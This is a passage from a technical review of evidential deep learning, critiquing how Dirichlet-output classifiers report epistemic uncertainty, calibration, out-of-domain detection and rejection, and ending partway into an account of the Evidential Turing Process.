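For ordinary probabilities, some losses have their lowest expected value when the forecaster reports the true probability. Statisticians call these losses proper scoring rules, and cross-entropy is one of them. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.7, the expected cross-entropy is 0.611 for a forecaster who reports 0.7, 0.693 for one who reports 0.5, and 0.765 for one who reports 0.9.

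In evidential training, the forecaster reports a whole distribution over probability vectors, and the loss compares that report with a single label. If the forecaster's real belief is a distribution Q, the expected loss is the report's average loss when π is drawn from Q and the label is drawn from π. With two classes, the chance that the label is 1 is the mean probability of class 1 under Q, so nothing else about Q affects the expected loss. A forecaster who knows nothing, with the belief Dir(1, 1), therefore has the same expected loss for every possible report as one who is certain that the probability is 0.5. The same report is best for both, so honesty can't be the best strategy for both unless the loss is indifferent between their two honest reports. Bengs and colleagues conclude that no meaningful loss of this kind rewards a faithful report.

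Shen and colleagues consider the 2023 result to be of limited use because it covers only losses that score a distribution against labels. They are right that it doesn't cover distillation, in which a network copies a distribution given by the predictions of many other networks. But they are wrong to say the same of the standard reverse-KL losses, since each of those can be computed from the predicted Dirichlet and one label, which is the form the result covers. The fixed target Dir(α₀ + νη(x)) is an instance of the result, because it depends on the class probabilities and not on any beliefs about them.

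### One loss, many widths

Another failing of the marginal-likelihood loss, log S − log α_y, is that it depends only on the mean probabilities. For both Dir(2, 1) and Dir(200, 100), the loss is log(3/2) = 0.405 if the label is the first class and log 3 = 1.099 if it is the second. The loss therefore cannot distinguish between the two distributions, however much data there is, even though their vacuities are 0.667 and 0.007.

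Jürgens and colleagues prove that this holds for Dirichlet outputs in general and call the width unidentifiable. Adding a penalty determines the width. Because the penalty doesn't conflict with the fit, it selects the flattest of the Dirichlets that fit equally well. With α = e + 1 and true probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, a very light penalty would select Dir(2, 1). Under the expected cross-entropy, the same light penalty leads to an extremely narrow distribution. Two reasonable-looking losses can therefore produce opposite extremes of epistemic uncertainty, even with the same unlimited data.

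Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points from different random starting weights, for up to 15,000 epochs. With the marginal-likelihood loss, the predicted parameters differed widely between runs. With the expected cross-entropy and no penalty, the parameters were still growing when training ended. Adding a penalty reduced both the variation and the growth.

### A reference to compare with

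Judging whether a reported uncertainty is wrong requires some idea of the right one. Jürgens and colleagues define it by repeating the whole learning process. Each repetition draws a new training set of the same size from the same source, trains an ordinary classifier on it, and records the probability the classifier gives for input x. After many repetitions, the spread of these probabilities shows how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. Jürgens and colleagues call the distribution of these predictions the reference distribution, and argue that an evidential network should reproduce it in a single pass.

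This standard is frequentist and isn't presented as the truth about epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much predictions vary when the network is retrained on newly drawn training sets, and that variation depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. It misses any error that all the training runs share, although comparing their average prediction with the true probability would reveal it. Computing the standard exactly requires drawing new training sets at will, so the tests use simulated data.

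For the 70/30 stroke, if the classifier only counted labels, its estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.046 with 100 strokes and 0.014 with 1,000. The fixed target, Dir(8, 4), has a standard deviation of 0.13 in both cases.

Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget". They rewrite the penalised loss as an equivalent problem, in which training minimises the fitting error while holding the total epistemic uncertainty over all training points at a fixed level. That level depends on λ and not on the evidence in the data, so training can only distribute the uncertainty among the points. They also prove that, for any source of data, the result differs from the reference distribution for some value of λ and some input. This is a weak result on its own, because a different λ might do better. The fixed budget makes the problem much more serious, because a λ tuned to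 match the reference at one sample size will be wrong at another.

In their classification experiment, each input x was a single number between 0 and 0.5, and the label was 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. Because the labels are so noisy, a network needs many of them to learn the curve. They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points and, for each size, built the reference from 100 resampled sets. The evidential networks had the same small architecture as the ordinary ones, and the penalised versions used λ = 0.01.

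Without a penalty, the expected cross-entropy produced 95% bands so narrow that the output was practically a point, even with 100 training examples. The penalty widened the bands, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no training data. The marginal-likelihood loss gave wider bands in the run shown, but other runs on the same data looked very different. Across six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, the distance to the reference stayed relatively high in regions with and without data, and the pattern changed little.

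Although a one-dimensional curve is very different from a photograph, it is a favourable test of the evidential method. A small network can fit the curve easily, so a failure is hard to blame on the difficulty of the task.

### Is a ranking enough?

The usual reply to these criticisms is that most applications don't need the uncertainty scores to be meaningful in themselves. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting out-of-domain inputs, resisting adversarial attacks and choosing examples to label require only a ranking of the inputs. They think this probably explains why evidential methods often do well at such tasks. They also suggest that the scores may act as estimates of how densely the training data fill the feature space, but call for more research on that point.

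The reply holds for separating out-of-domain images from familiar ones, as long as the network happens to extrapolate towards low evidence. It's much less convincing within the domain. At the fixed target with ν = 10, the mutual information is 0.040 for an image equally likely to belong to either of two classes and 0.035 for one whose label is certain, regardless of how many examples of either the network has seen. Ranking familiar images by this score would therefore order them by class overlap, and a researcher who wanted to find and label more crossed 7s would get the hooked strokes instead.

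A fixed vacuity threshold also fails, because the vacuity of familiar images depends on λ. A two-class system that rejects every image with a vacuity above 0.5 would reject all familiar images if trained to its target with λ = 1, since each would have a vacuity of 0.667. With λ = 0.1, it would reject none of them. Choosing the threshold after training, on held-out data, avoids this problem, but the choice has to be repeated for every new λ.

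Some researchers defend the method more modestly, as a rule of thumb, without claiming that it measures epistemic uncertainty. This defence goes back to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022), which studied evidential networks that predict a quantity instead of a class and traced their apparent success to the way the predicted uncertainties converge during training. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) rely on it in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, for a model of search results. Their network outputs separate distributions for how relevant an item is and how likely users are to look at its position on the page. They prove that their objective can also reach its optimum by shrinking every distribution to a point, but they still use it because it captured uncertainty about previously unseen data in their experiments.

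Such success has a plausible explanation. If evidence keeps growing throughout training, as it did for 15,000 epochs in the simulation without a penalty, it may grow faster for inputs with many similar training examples. If training stopped early, the network would then have more evidence where it has more data. But the reported uncertainty would depend on when training stopped, which is no better a basis for it than λ. Such a heuristic can be useful if it has been tested on the task at hand, but it has to be retested when the data, the network or the training schedule changes.

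### A test of epistemic calibration

Most of the evidence so far comes from theory and simulations, because the reference distribution is unavailable for real data. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for two-class problems that needs only labelled test data. The test checks epistemic calibration, which groups predictions by their whole second-order distribution instead of by probability alone, as ordinary calibration does. Epistemic calibration requires the frequency of class 1 in each group to equal the mean of that group's distribution.

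Requiring calibration for each combination of mean and spread is stricter than requiring it for each mean alone. Suppose a model gives 200 images a mean probability of 0.7 for class 1, with a small spread for half of them and a large spread for the rest. If 80 of the small-spread images and 60 of the large-spread images belong to class 1, the overall frequency is 70% and the ordinary calibration error is zero. Grouping the images by spread reveals an error of 0.1 in each half. A model meets the stricter requirement only if, among images with the same mean, the spread gives no further information about the label.

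Hoarau restates the condition to include the spread explicitly. Let φ be a probability drawn from the predicted distribution and r the true frequency in the group. The model is epistemically calibrated if the average of (r − φ)² equals the distribution's variance. The test statistic, the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE), is the average gap between these two quantities over groups of similar predictions.

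The restated test can detect a mean that is wrong for a particular group, but not a spread that is too wide or too narrow. For any distribution of φ with mean m, the average of (r − φ)² is (r − m)² plus the variance. Subtracting the variance leaves (r − m)², which doesn't depend on the spread. With r = 0.7, the error is 0.0011 for both Dir(8, 4) and Dir(800, 400), although the second expresses a hundred times as much evidence.

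The experiments compared Bayesian, ensemble and dropout methods, along with some simpler scores, but no evidential network. On two overlapping clouds of points, a Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated. A random forest was the worst of the methods for which the test was designed, but its error fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50. For CIFAR-10, Hoarau compressed the images with an autoencoder and set ten tasks, each separating one class from the other nine. The random forest again did worst, with an EECE of about 0.04, while dropout, a deep ensemble and a Bayesian neural network stayed at or below 0.01. The logistic regression came second to last and had the most variable results because its error was 0.24 on trucks, although it rounded to 0.00 on the other nine classes. The errors are squared, so 0.01 corresponds to a mean that is off by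 0.1.

An evidential network would probably pass the test easily. If it reached its target with λ = 0.001, its mean for the 70/30 stroke would be 0.6996 and its EECE would be practically zero, but its vacuity of 0.002 would still be set by the researcher's choice of λ.

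## Why calibration, shift detection and rejection conflict

A classifier that does well on one measure of uncertainty won't necessarily do well on the others. But total calibration, as Kandemir and colleagues define it, requires one predictor to quantify model misfit (measured by NLL), class overlap (by ECE) and domain mismatch (by AUROC).

### What the three measures can show

Misfit is the average KL divergence from the true class probabilities to the predicted ones. It equals the expected NLL minus a constant that depends only on how much the classes overlap. So, apart from sampling error, two classifiers tested on the same data differ in misfit by as much as they differ in NLL. But nobody knows the constant for a real data set, so an NLL of 0.3 could mean a poor fit to clear images or a perfect fit to ambiguous ones.

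Class overlap at an input is the best possible classifier's error rate there. It is 0.5 for the hooked stroke and zero for a clear 7. (The published formula takes the smaller of this error rate and its complement, which makes no difference with two classes but gives 0.1 instead of 0.9 for ten equally likely digits.) One label per input isn't enough to measure the overlap, so Kandemir and colleagues use ECE instead.

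ECE is a poor substitute. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of 1s and 7s, where 80% of the digits are clear and 20% are hooked strokes equally likely to be either. The table compares three ways of predicting them.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities: 1 for clear images, 0.5 for hooked strokes | 90% | 0 | 0.14 |
| The best guess, always with a probability of 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 0.33 |
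| 50/50 for every image | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

All three have a perfect ECE, but only the true probabilities reveal which images are ambiguous. The NLL does tell them apart.

Kandemir and colleagues built a baseline, the evidential neural process, and trained it to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, where it performed like the 50/50 predictor. Its error rate was 50.0%, and its NLL was 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is what a constant 50/50 answer would give. Yet its ECE of 0.8% was the lowest of the four models they compared.

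Domain mismatch is the rarity of an input under the distribution that produces familiar images. That distribution is also unknown, so researchers use the AUROC against a chosen foreign data set instead. Even at an AUROC of 90%, a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images catches only 57% of foreign ones if the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

### How a flat prior dilutes confidence

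With the losses that have a fixed target, Dir(1 + νη), the network's best output includes one unit for every class, whatever the image. If the classes don't overlap, the mean probability of the correct class is

(1 + ν) / (K + ν)

The table gives this confidence for a classifier that is always right and should therefore report 1.

| Target evidence ν | Confidence with 10 classes | Confidence with 100 classes |
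|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

A perfect classifier's ECE is the gap between its confidence and 1, which is 0.45 with ten classes and ν = 10. When classes overlap, the mean predicted probability of class k is (1 − u)η_k + u/K, where η_k is the true probability and u = K/(K + ν) is the vacuity of familiar images. The output is therefore a mixture of the true probabilities and a uniform distribution, with weight u on the uniform part.

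Any prior that favours equal probabilities has some effect of this kind. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, work through the simplest case, in which a learner has seen s examples of class 1 among N and estimates its probability as (s + a)/(N + 2a). The estimate is unbiased only if a = 0, but then a single observation of class 1 gives a probability of 1 and a variance of zero. With a = 1, the flat prior, it gives a more sensible 2/3. They conclude that calibration where data are plentiful must be judged separately from caution where data are scarce.

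In that example the bias fades as observations accumulate, and the estimate is 0.999 after 1,000 examples of class 1. With a fixed target the bias remains, so an evidential network with two classes and ν = 10 still gives a clear image a confidence of 0.92.

Label smoothing, an older training technique, mixes the labels with a uniform distribution. For images without class overlap, the diluted evidential mean equals a smoothed label with weight K/(K + ν), which is 0.09 for ten classes and ν = 100. When Hofman and colleagues applied label smoothing to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC for detecting foreign images fell from 87.2% to 76.7% on those that resemble the training classes, and from 91.2% to 83.0% on more distant ones. On ImageNet, detection hardly changed, but the area under the accuracy-rejection curve fell from 92.7% to 90.5%. An evidential network can also use S for detection,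 so it needn't suffer the same loss. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that lower confidence everywhere makes a classifier safer.

### Does a strong penalty buy better detection?

Kandemir and colleagues argue that methods such as those of Sensoy and colleagues and of Malinin and Gales detect foreign inputs with strong penalties, which distort the class probabilities. The dilution table confirms this distortion, but it is doubtful that strong penalties improve detection. Shen and colleagues improved detection by weakening the penalties, and Chen and colleagues did so by dropping the KL penalty. At the fixed target, a larger ν brings the mean closer to the true probabilities and also allows a larger gap between the evidence for familiar and foreign images, so there is no trade-off between accurate probabilities and detection in that calculation.

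Kandemir and colleagues provide an indirect test by comparing the 2018 evidential method with a Bayesian neural network, which has no Dirichlet penalty, on five data sets. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Training data | ECE, Bayesian | ECE, evidential | AUROC, Bayesian | AUROC, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 14.4 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 55.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.7 | 3.7 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
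| House numbers | 6.5 | 4.0 | 86.2 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 5.3 | 97.2 | 89.6 |

If the penalty improved detection but worsened calibration, the evidential network should have a higher AUROC and a higher ECE. This doesn't happen in any of the five rows. The network was better on both measures for clothing and house numbers, worse on both for reviews and CIFAR-10, and better calibrated but worse at detection on CIFAR-100. These results can't settle whether the penalty causes such a trade-off, because the two methods differ in much more than the penalty and some of the gaps are within the variation between runs. A proper test would vary λ alone and report both measures.

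Weakening the penalty can still harm calibration, because real classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a ten-class network gives every image the target confidence and labels 85% of test images correctly. With ν = 1,000, its confidence is 0.99 and its ECE is 0.14. With ν = 50, its confidence is 0.85 and its ECE is zero, although its confidence is the same for errors and correct answers. Detection might well be better with ν = 1,000. The conflict arises because one setting controls both the confidence and the amount of evidence.

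Temperature scaling adjusts an ordinary classifier's confidence separately, after training, by dividing all its logits by a constant chosen to minimise the loss on held-out images. A practitioner could also recalibrate an evidential network's mean and leave S unchanged, but the reported probabilities would then no longer be the mean of the reported Dirichlet.

### Equal scores for ambiguous and foreign images

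Kandemir and colleagues compute their AUROC from the entropy of the mean class probabilities, a score that mixes class overlap with domain mismatch.

With ten classes and ν = 100, the hooked stroke's target has α = 51 for the 1 and the 7 and α = 1 for the other digits, so the entropy of the mean is 1.05. A photograph of a cat would also have an entropy of 1.05 if it received 29 units of evidence, all for one digit. Chen and colleagues' average for foreign images with the KL penalty was 29 units. A system that rejects everything above 1.0 would reject both images without distinguishing the one to return to the writer from the one to discard.

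When entropy is used to detect out-of-domain images, a classifier gets a lower AUROC for being appropriately uncertain about ambiguous in-domain images. Suppose 10% of the in-domain test images are truly ambiguous, and the classifier correctly gives them higher entropy than any out-of-domain image. Its AUROC can't exceed 90%, even if it ranks everything else perfectly. Another classifier that is overconfident on the ambiguous images could score 100%.

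Vacuity does separate the stroke (0.09) from the cat (0.26) in the example. But the original 2018 loss would undo this separation because it removes evidence where classes overlap.

### Is a blurred photograph still in the domain?

So far the out-of-domain example has been a picture of a cat, which nobody would want a digit recogniser to label. Most shifts are more gradual. A photograph of a dog can be blurred a lot and still show a dog, and no particular degree of blur takes it out of the domain.

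Kandemir and colleagues treat corrupted images as difficult but familiar. They measured ECE on images with 19 kinds of corruption, including motion blur, fog and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, also require a label for corrupted images and count every rejection of one as an error. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, included corrupted images among the out-of-domain images in their detection tests, and Mucsányi and colleagues scored methods on how well they recognised corrupted images.

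Tests of calibration and tests of shift detection require opposite behaviour. Suppose blur lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 60%. To stay calibrated, the classifier should lower its confidence to about 0.6 and keep answering. A perfect corruption detector would reject all the blurred images, including the 60% that the classifier can still label correctly, and would have an error rate of 100% by Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's count. Uncertainty that rises with the severity of the blur suits both aims, but setting a threshold means favouring one of them.

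Lowering confidence where data are sparse can even make calibration worse. Grefsrud and colleagues tested classifiers on artificial data with known class probabilities. In the sparse outskirts of one data set, the neural networks extrapolated confidently and matched the true probabilities almost perfectly. Two Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a mixture model, moved towards 50/50 there and were less well calibrated. The networks' success was partly luck, since the same networks were badly wrong in the outskirts of a second data set. Without data from a region, a classifier has no basis for determining whether confident extrapolation will be accurate there.

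### Chow's rule

A system that can decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. Chi-Keung Chow, who published on character recognition in 1957 and on the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, gave his name to the standard one. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a rejection cost d and a correct answer cost nothing. The expected cost of answering is one minus the highest class probability, so the system should reject whenever

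1 − max_k π_k > d

With d = 0.2, the classifier answers only when its highest class probability is at least 0.8. It would label a clear 7 and reject the hooked stroke. No other rule has a lower expected loss if the class probabilities are correct.

That condition makes calibration essential. An evidential network with ten classes and ν = 10 gives every clear digit a confidence of 0.55, so Chow's rule with d = 0.2 would reject all of them, even though the network labels them correctly. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 would accept these digits, but the threshold would no longer reflect the rejection cost d.

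Chow's rule also assumes that one of the classes is correct. When a digit classifier is shown a cat, every answer is wrong, so the loss from answering is 1 whatever the class probabilities are. If the classifier gives the cat a 99% probability of being a 2, it will still answer under this rule, even if it is well calibrated on digits.

### Reject or classify

The usual remedy is to add a second score that measures how unusual the input is. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call this procedure reject-or-classify. The system computes scores for held-out familiar images and sets the threshold at their 95th percentile. It rejects any new image that scores above the threshold and labels the rest using the softmax probabilities. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz credit the procedure to Chow, although his rule uses the class probabilities and has no separate score.

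They find three faults in this procedure. First, it ignores the class probabilities when it rejects, so it may discard an odd-looking image that is easy to label. Second, it accepts or rejects with complete certainty. By design it rejects 5% of familiar images and gives their true classes a probability of zero, which makes its NLL infinite. Third, it does not correct a poorly scaled score, such as one that grows too slowly as images get stranger.

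If the score is vacuity, the right threshold depends on the number of classes as well as on λ. With ν = 100, the target vacuity for familiar images is 0.09 with ten classes and 0.5 with 100. A cut-off of 0.3 that works on digits would reject every familiar image in a 100-class system trained with the same setting.

Even a threshold set on one half of a data set may fail on the other. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz divided the ImageNet validation images in two, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. With the Mahalanobis distance as the score, the error rate was 24.9% on the tuning half and 34.1% on the test half. With the highest logit as the score, it was 25.1% and 25.2%, so the classifier was about equally accurate on both halves. The Mahalanobis detector must therefore have rejected at least 9% of the test images even though the classifier had labelled them correctly, while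 the threshold was meant to reject only 5% of all images. One possible cause is that the detector's statistics fitted the tuning images too closely.

### Unified uncertainty calibration

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz propose treating rejection as one more class. Their method starts from the same 95th percentile, but relabels the 5% of held-out images above it as "foreign". It then fits a curve that converts the uncertainty score into an extra logit by minimising cross-entropy on the relabelled images. A softmax over all K + 1 logits gives the final probabilities, and the system rejects an image when the extra logit is the largest. Training and tuning use no actual foreign images.

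Suppose the logits for 1 and 7 are 5 and 1, and unusual handwriting produces an extra logit of 4. The probabilities are 0.72 for a 1, 0.01 for a 7 and 0.27 for "foreign", so the system answers "1" with reduced confidence. For a hooked stroke with logits of 2 and 2 and an extra logit of 2.5, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45, so the system rejects the image even though it is less unusual than the first. Reject-or-classify can't trade the two kinds of uncertainty against each other in this way.

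An evidential classifier's K belief masses and its vacuity also sum to one. If the evidence for class k is exp(z_k), these K + 1 values are exactly a softmax over the K logits and an extra logit fixed at log K. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz replace the constant log K with a quantity that depends on the image and is fitted to held-out data.

The unified method was tested on ImageNet with several uncertainty scores. The table gives percentage error rates on the reject-or-classify task, with the change due to the unified method in brackets. For foreign images, an error is a failure to reject.

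| Test images | Correct response | Highest logit | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, test half | Label | 25.2 (+0.2) | 34.1 (−0.5) | 27.4 (−0.3) |
| Corrupted ImageNet | Label | 67.7 (+0.5) | 77.1 (+0.2) | 72.7 (+1.0) |
| Artistic renditions | Label | 79.8 (+0.4) | 87.4 (0.0) | 81.4 (+0.7) |
| NINCO (similar foreign objects) | Reject | 77.2 (−2.2) | 30.8 (−0.4) | 73.3 (−5.1) |
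| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | Reject | 51.8 (−3.5) | 16.5 (−2.2) | 58.5 (−7.4) |
| Textures | Reject | 52.9 (−2.9) | 28.0 (−3.1) | 10.5 (−1.2) |

The method rejects up to 7.4 percentage points more foreign images, but with every score it is slightly worse at labelling corrupted ones. ECE improves in most tests, by up to 5.3 points, but worsens by up to 2.9 points on the artistic renditions. The conflict over shifted images remains, though these losses are mostly smaller than the gains.

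The choice of uncertainty score matters far more than the method of combining it with the class probabilities. On NINCO, the highest logit missed 77.2% of the foreign images, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 30.8%. But the Mahalanobis distance also rejected many more familiar images than intended, so part of its advantage comes from rejecting more images overall. What the extra class can learn is also limited, because all its training examples are familiar images that happened to have high scores. The fitted curve can't recognise a foreign image if its score is low.

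### Independent tests of evidential classifiers

Grefsrud and colleagues compared the 2018 evidential method with five others on two artificial data sets. Each point had two coordinates, and its class probabilities depended only on its distance from the origin. The training sets ranged from 250 to 10,000 points. Within the domain, all six methods were reasonably well calibrated, and more data improved their calibration.

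The evidential network's uncertainty was less useful. Its average uncertainty on familiar test points rose as the training set grew, while that of the other five methods fell or stayed level. A fixed target explains why it wouldn't fall, but not why it rose. Far from the training data, the evidential network and the other networks with ReLU hidden units mostly had uncertainty close to zero, while the Gaussian process predicted close to 50/50 with high uncertainty. Replacing ReLU with tanh helped only sometimes.

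In an additional test, the two classes had identical distributions, so the right probability was 0.5 everywhere. With a light enough penalty, the evidential network was the only neural method to predict 0.5 far from the data, but it did so with almost no uncertainty, even though it had seen no examples there. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from these simple data sets. Still, the exact probabilities were available and the inputs had only two coordinates, so the failure is hard to blame on the difficulty of the problem.

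Two comparisons from 2026 use photographs. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray trained several methods on CIFAR-10 as baselines for a new detector and used vacuity as the evidential score. Hofman and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and started from pretrained weights in the ImageNet experiments. The table compares the 2018 evidential method with a single ordinary network. All figures except the NLL are percentages.

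| Comparison | Measure | Ordinary | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| | ECE | 2.2 | 19.4 |
| | NLL | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| | AUROC, mean of three foreign sets | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| Hofman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| | AUROC, similar foreign images | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| | AUROC, distant foreign images | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| Hofman and colleagues, ImageNet | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | 92.7 | 90.7 |
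| | AUROC, similar foreign images | 77.7 | 73.5 |
| | AUROC, distant foreign images | 77.9 | 74.3 |

The evidential network does worse in every row. Its ECE in Ray's test shows that it was underconfident on at least some images. If it had been overconfident throughout, its average confidence would have been its accuracy plus its ECE, or 101.4%, which is impossible. Dilution by the flat prior would produce this kind of underconfidence.

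Ray's comparison is weak evidence, though. All the baselines except the ensemble come from a single random seed, and the ordinary network's accuracy of 87.1% is suspiciously low, given that the same network with dropout reached 93.0%. The evidential network did better than the ordinary one on one of the three foreign sets, pure random noise, by 93.7% to 91.4%.

The results of Hofman and colleagues are more reliable because they averaged three runs and gave every method the same base network. The gap for distant foreign images is within the variation between runs on CIFAR-10, but the gaps on ImageNet are several times larger than that variation. The rejection result may be slightly unfair to the evidential method, because the benchmark ranks images by total uncertainty where a method defines it and otherwise by the score in the original paper. For the 2018 method that score was probably vacuity,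 so a network with plenty of evidence for both a 1 and a 7 would accept the hooked stroke and misclassify it half the time.

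## The Evidential Turing Process: one model for all three demands

Kandemir and colleagues attribute the conflict between calibration and shift detection to which parts of a model are random. A Bayesian neural network has random weights, which all images share. An evidential network has fixed weights and a separate random probability vector for each image. They argue that each design can meet only some of the demands of total calibration, and that a model with both kinds of randomness can meet all of them. Their model of this type is the Evidential Turing Process (ETP), which they published in 2021 and revised in 2022.

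### Shared and local randomness

In their terms, a model with random weights is a parametric Bayesian model. Write θ for the weights and h_k for the probability that a network with those weights gives class k for a certain image. Training turns a prior distribution over θ into a posterior. The variance of a 0-or-1 label for class k then has two parts:

Var[y = k] = Var_θ[h_k] + E_θ[h_k(1 − h_k)]

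The first term is the reducible model uncertainty. It measures how much predictions differ across plausible weight settings, and more training data should remove it. The second is the data uncertainty, the randomness that would remain in the label even if the right weights were known.

An evidential Bayesian model has π in place of θ:

Var[y = k] = Var_π[π_k] + E_π[π_k(1 − π_k)]

This is the variance split for a single Dirichlet. Most authors call the first term epistemic, but Kandemir and colleagues call it irreducible model uncertainty because the distribution of π depends on a single image and doesn't narrow as the training set grows.

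A complete Bayesian model draws θ first, then draws π from a distribution that depends on both θ and the image, and finally draws the label from π. Its variance has three parts:

Var[y = k] = Var_θ[E[π_k | θ]] + E_θ[Var[π_k | θ]] + E_θ[E[π_k(1 − π_k) | θ]]

Suppose that half of the plausible weight settings output Dir(8, 2) for the 70/30 stroke and the other half output Dir(6, 4).

| Term | Calculation | Value |
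|---|---|---|
| Reducible model uncertainty | Variance of the two means, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.010 |
| Irreducible model uncertainty | Average of 0.16/11 and 0.24/11 | 0.018 |
| Data uncertainty | Average of 0.16 × 10/11 and 0.24 × 10/11 | 0.182 |
| Total | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.210 |

If more data made every weight setting produce Dir(7, 3), the first term would fall to zero, but the second would still be 0.019.

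Kandemir and colleagues expect the shared variable to help with model misfit and domain mismatch. As data accumulate, the model should settle on the weights that fit best. For an image far from the training data, the plausible weight settings should give conflicting predictions, which makes their average flatter. The local variable should help with class overlap, because a network can compute the distribution of π directly, whereas the posterior over the weights can only be approximated. Haussmann, Gerwinn and Kandemir had already worked on a Bayesian form of evidential learning in *Bayesian Evidential Deep Learning with PAC Regularization* (2019).

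### Testing the argument

The reducible term is sure to vanish only if the posterior over θ shrinks to a point as the training set grows. The paper assumes this happens but calls it a conjecture. It argues informally that the constant that normalises the posterior after one more labelled image grows with the training set, making the posterior more peaked. But this constant is the probability the model gave the new label before the update. For a stroke that is a 1 half the time, it should settle near 0.5, however large the training set is. And when it is close to 1, the update hardly changes the posterior.

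Posteriors shrink to a point in many simple statistical models, but not in neural networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a network's weights but not its function, so no amount of data can single out one setting of the weights. The variance split only requires the predictions to agree, which is a weaker and more plausible condition.

The paper also tries to prove that the data uncertainty measures class overlap. Its proposition compares two binary cases and shows that the one with the higher unavoidable error rate also has the higher variance π(1 − π). The paper concludes that the two quantities are proportional, which doesn't follow. The variance is half the error rate at π = 0.5 (0.25 against 0.5) but nine tenths of it at π = 0.9 (0.09 against 0.1). With three classes, the case with the higher error rate can even have the lower variance. The unavoidable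 error rate is 0.6 for an image with class probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and 0.5 for one with (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but the variance for the most likely class is 0.24 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

The irreducible term is harder to interpret, because a stroke of a given shape has fixed true class probabilities, which could be learned from enough labelled strokes. The paper's appendix helps explain why the term remains. It treats evidential learning as Bayesian inference in a model that draws a new π from a flat Dirichlet for every image, then draws the label vector from a Gaussian with mean π and variance 0.5. Like the later analysis by Shen and colleagues, it interprets the squared error as a Gaussian likelihood and applies the KL penalty to the true class too.

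Two papers from May 2026 build on the Bayesian interpretation. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* starts from the same Dirichlet and Gaussian and adds an adjustable weight on the penalty. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* uses a form of Bayesian updating that replaces the likelihood with a loss, so it doesn't have to treat labels as Gaussian.

In the appendix's model, every image has its own independent π, so the labels of other images carry no information about it. Bayes' rule therefore gives each image one label's worth of evidence, however large the training set is. The fixed target that Shen and colleagues derived is correct inference in a model that doesn't suit the data, since strokes of the same shape share one true π. Single labels also can't separate the irreducible term from the data uncertainty because, as Bengs and colleagues showed, they give no information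 about the distribution of π beyond its mean.

It is also unclear which term should detect foreign images. The paper attributes detection to the shared variable, whose spread is the reducible term, but Kandemir and colleagues pair domain mismatch with the irreducible term in their conference slides. The case for the shared variable is weak anyway because, as Malinin and Gales noted, nobody can guarantee such disagreement in large networks. According to a later web summary of the work by Kandemir and colleagues, a complete model "guarantees total calibration". The paper presents this as a hypothesis, which is all the argument supports.

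### Neural processes and external memory

ETP combines two older designs to set the distribution of π for each image. One is the neural process, which Garnelo and colleagues introduced in *Neural Processes* (2018). An ordinary network learns one function from its training data, whereas a neural process learns a distribution over functions. It receives a few input-output pairs, the context set, and predicts the outputs for other inputs, the target set. For example, it might receive some of the pixels in a picture and fill in the rest.

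An encoder network turns each context pair into a vector. Averaging these vectors gives a summary that doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. A decoder then predicts each target output from this summary and the target input. The simplest version, the conditional neural process, has only these parts. The full version also uses the context to set a Gaussian distribution over a global variable. Each draw of this variable gives a different complete function, and the survey *The Neural Process Family* (2022) links the spread of these functions to the epistemic uncertainty that comes from having too little context. The attentive neural process replaces the plain average with one that gives more weight to context points similar to the target.

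A digit recogniser has no context set when it receives a single new image. ETP therefore summarises many small context sets in an external memory during training, so that it needs no context set afterwards. The neural Turing machine, a neural network that Graves, Wayne and Danihelka proposed in 2014, has this kind of memory and can read it by comparing a query with the stored contents.

Kandemir and colleagues define the combination, a Turing process, in general terms. The outputs are independent once θ is known, and the prior over θ has parameters M, the memory. When new data D arrive, M becomes r(M, D), where the designer chooses the function r. This update doesn't have to follow Bayes' rule, so the memory is a running summary of the data but not necessarily a Bayesian posterior.

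### From an image to a Dirichlet

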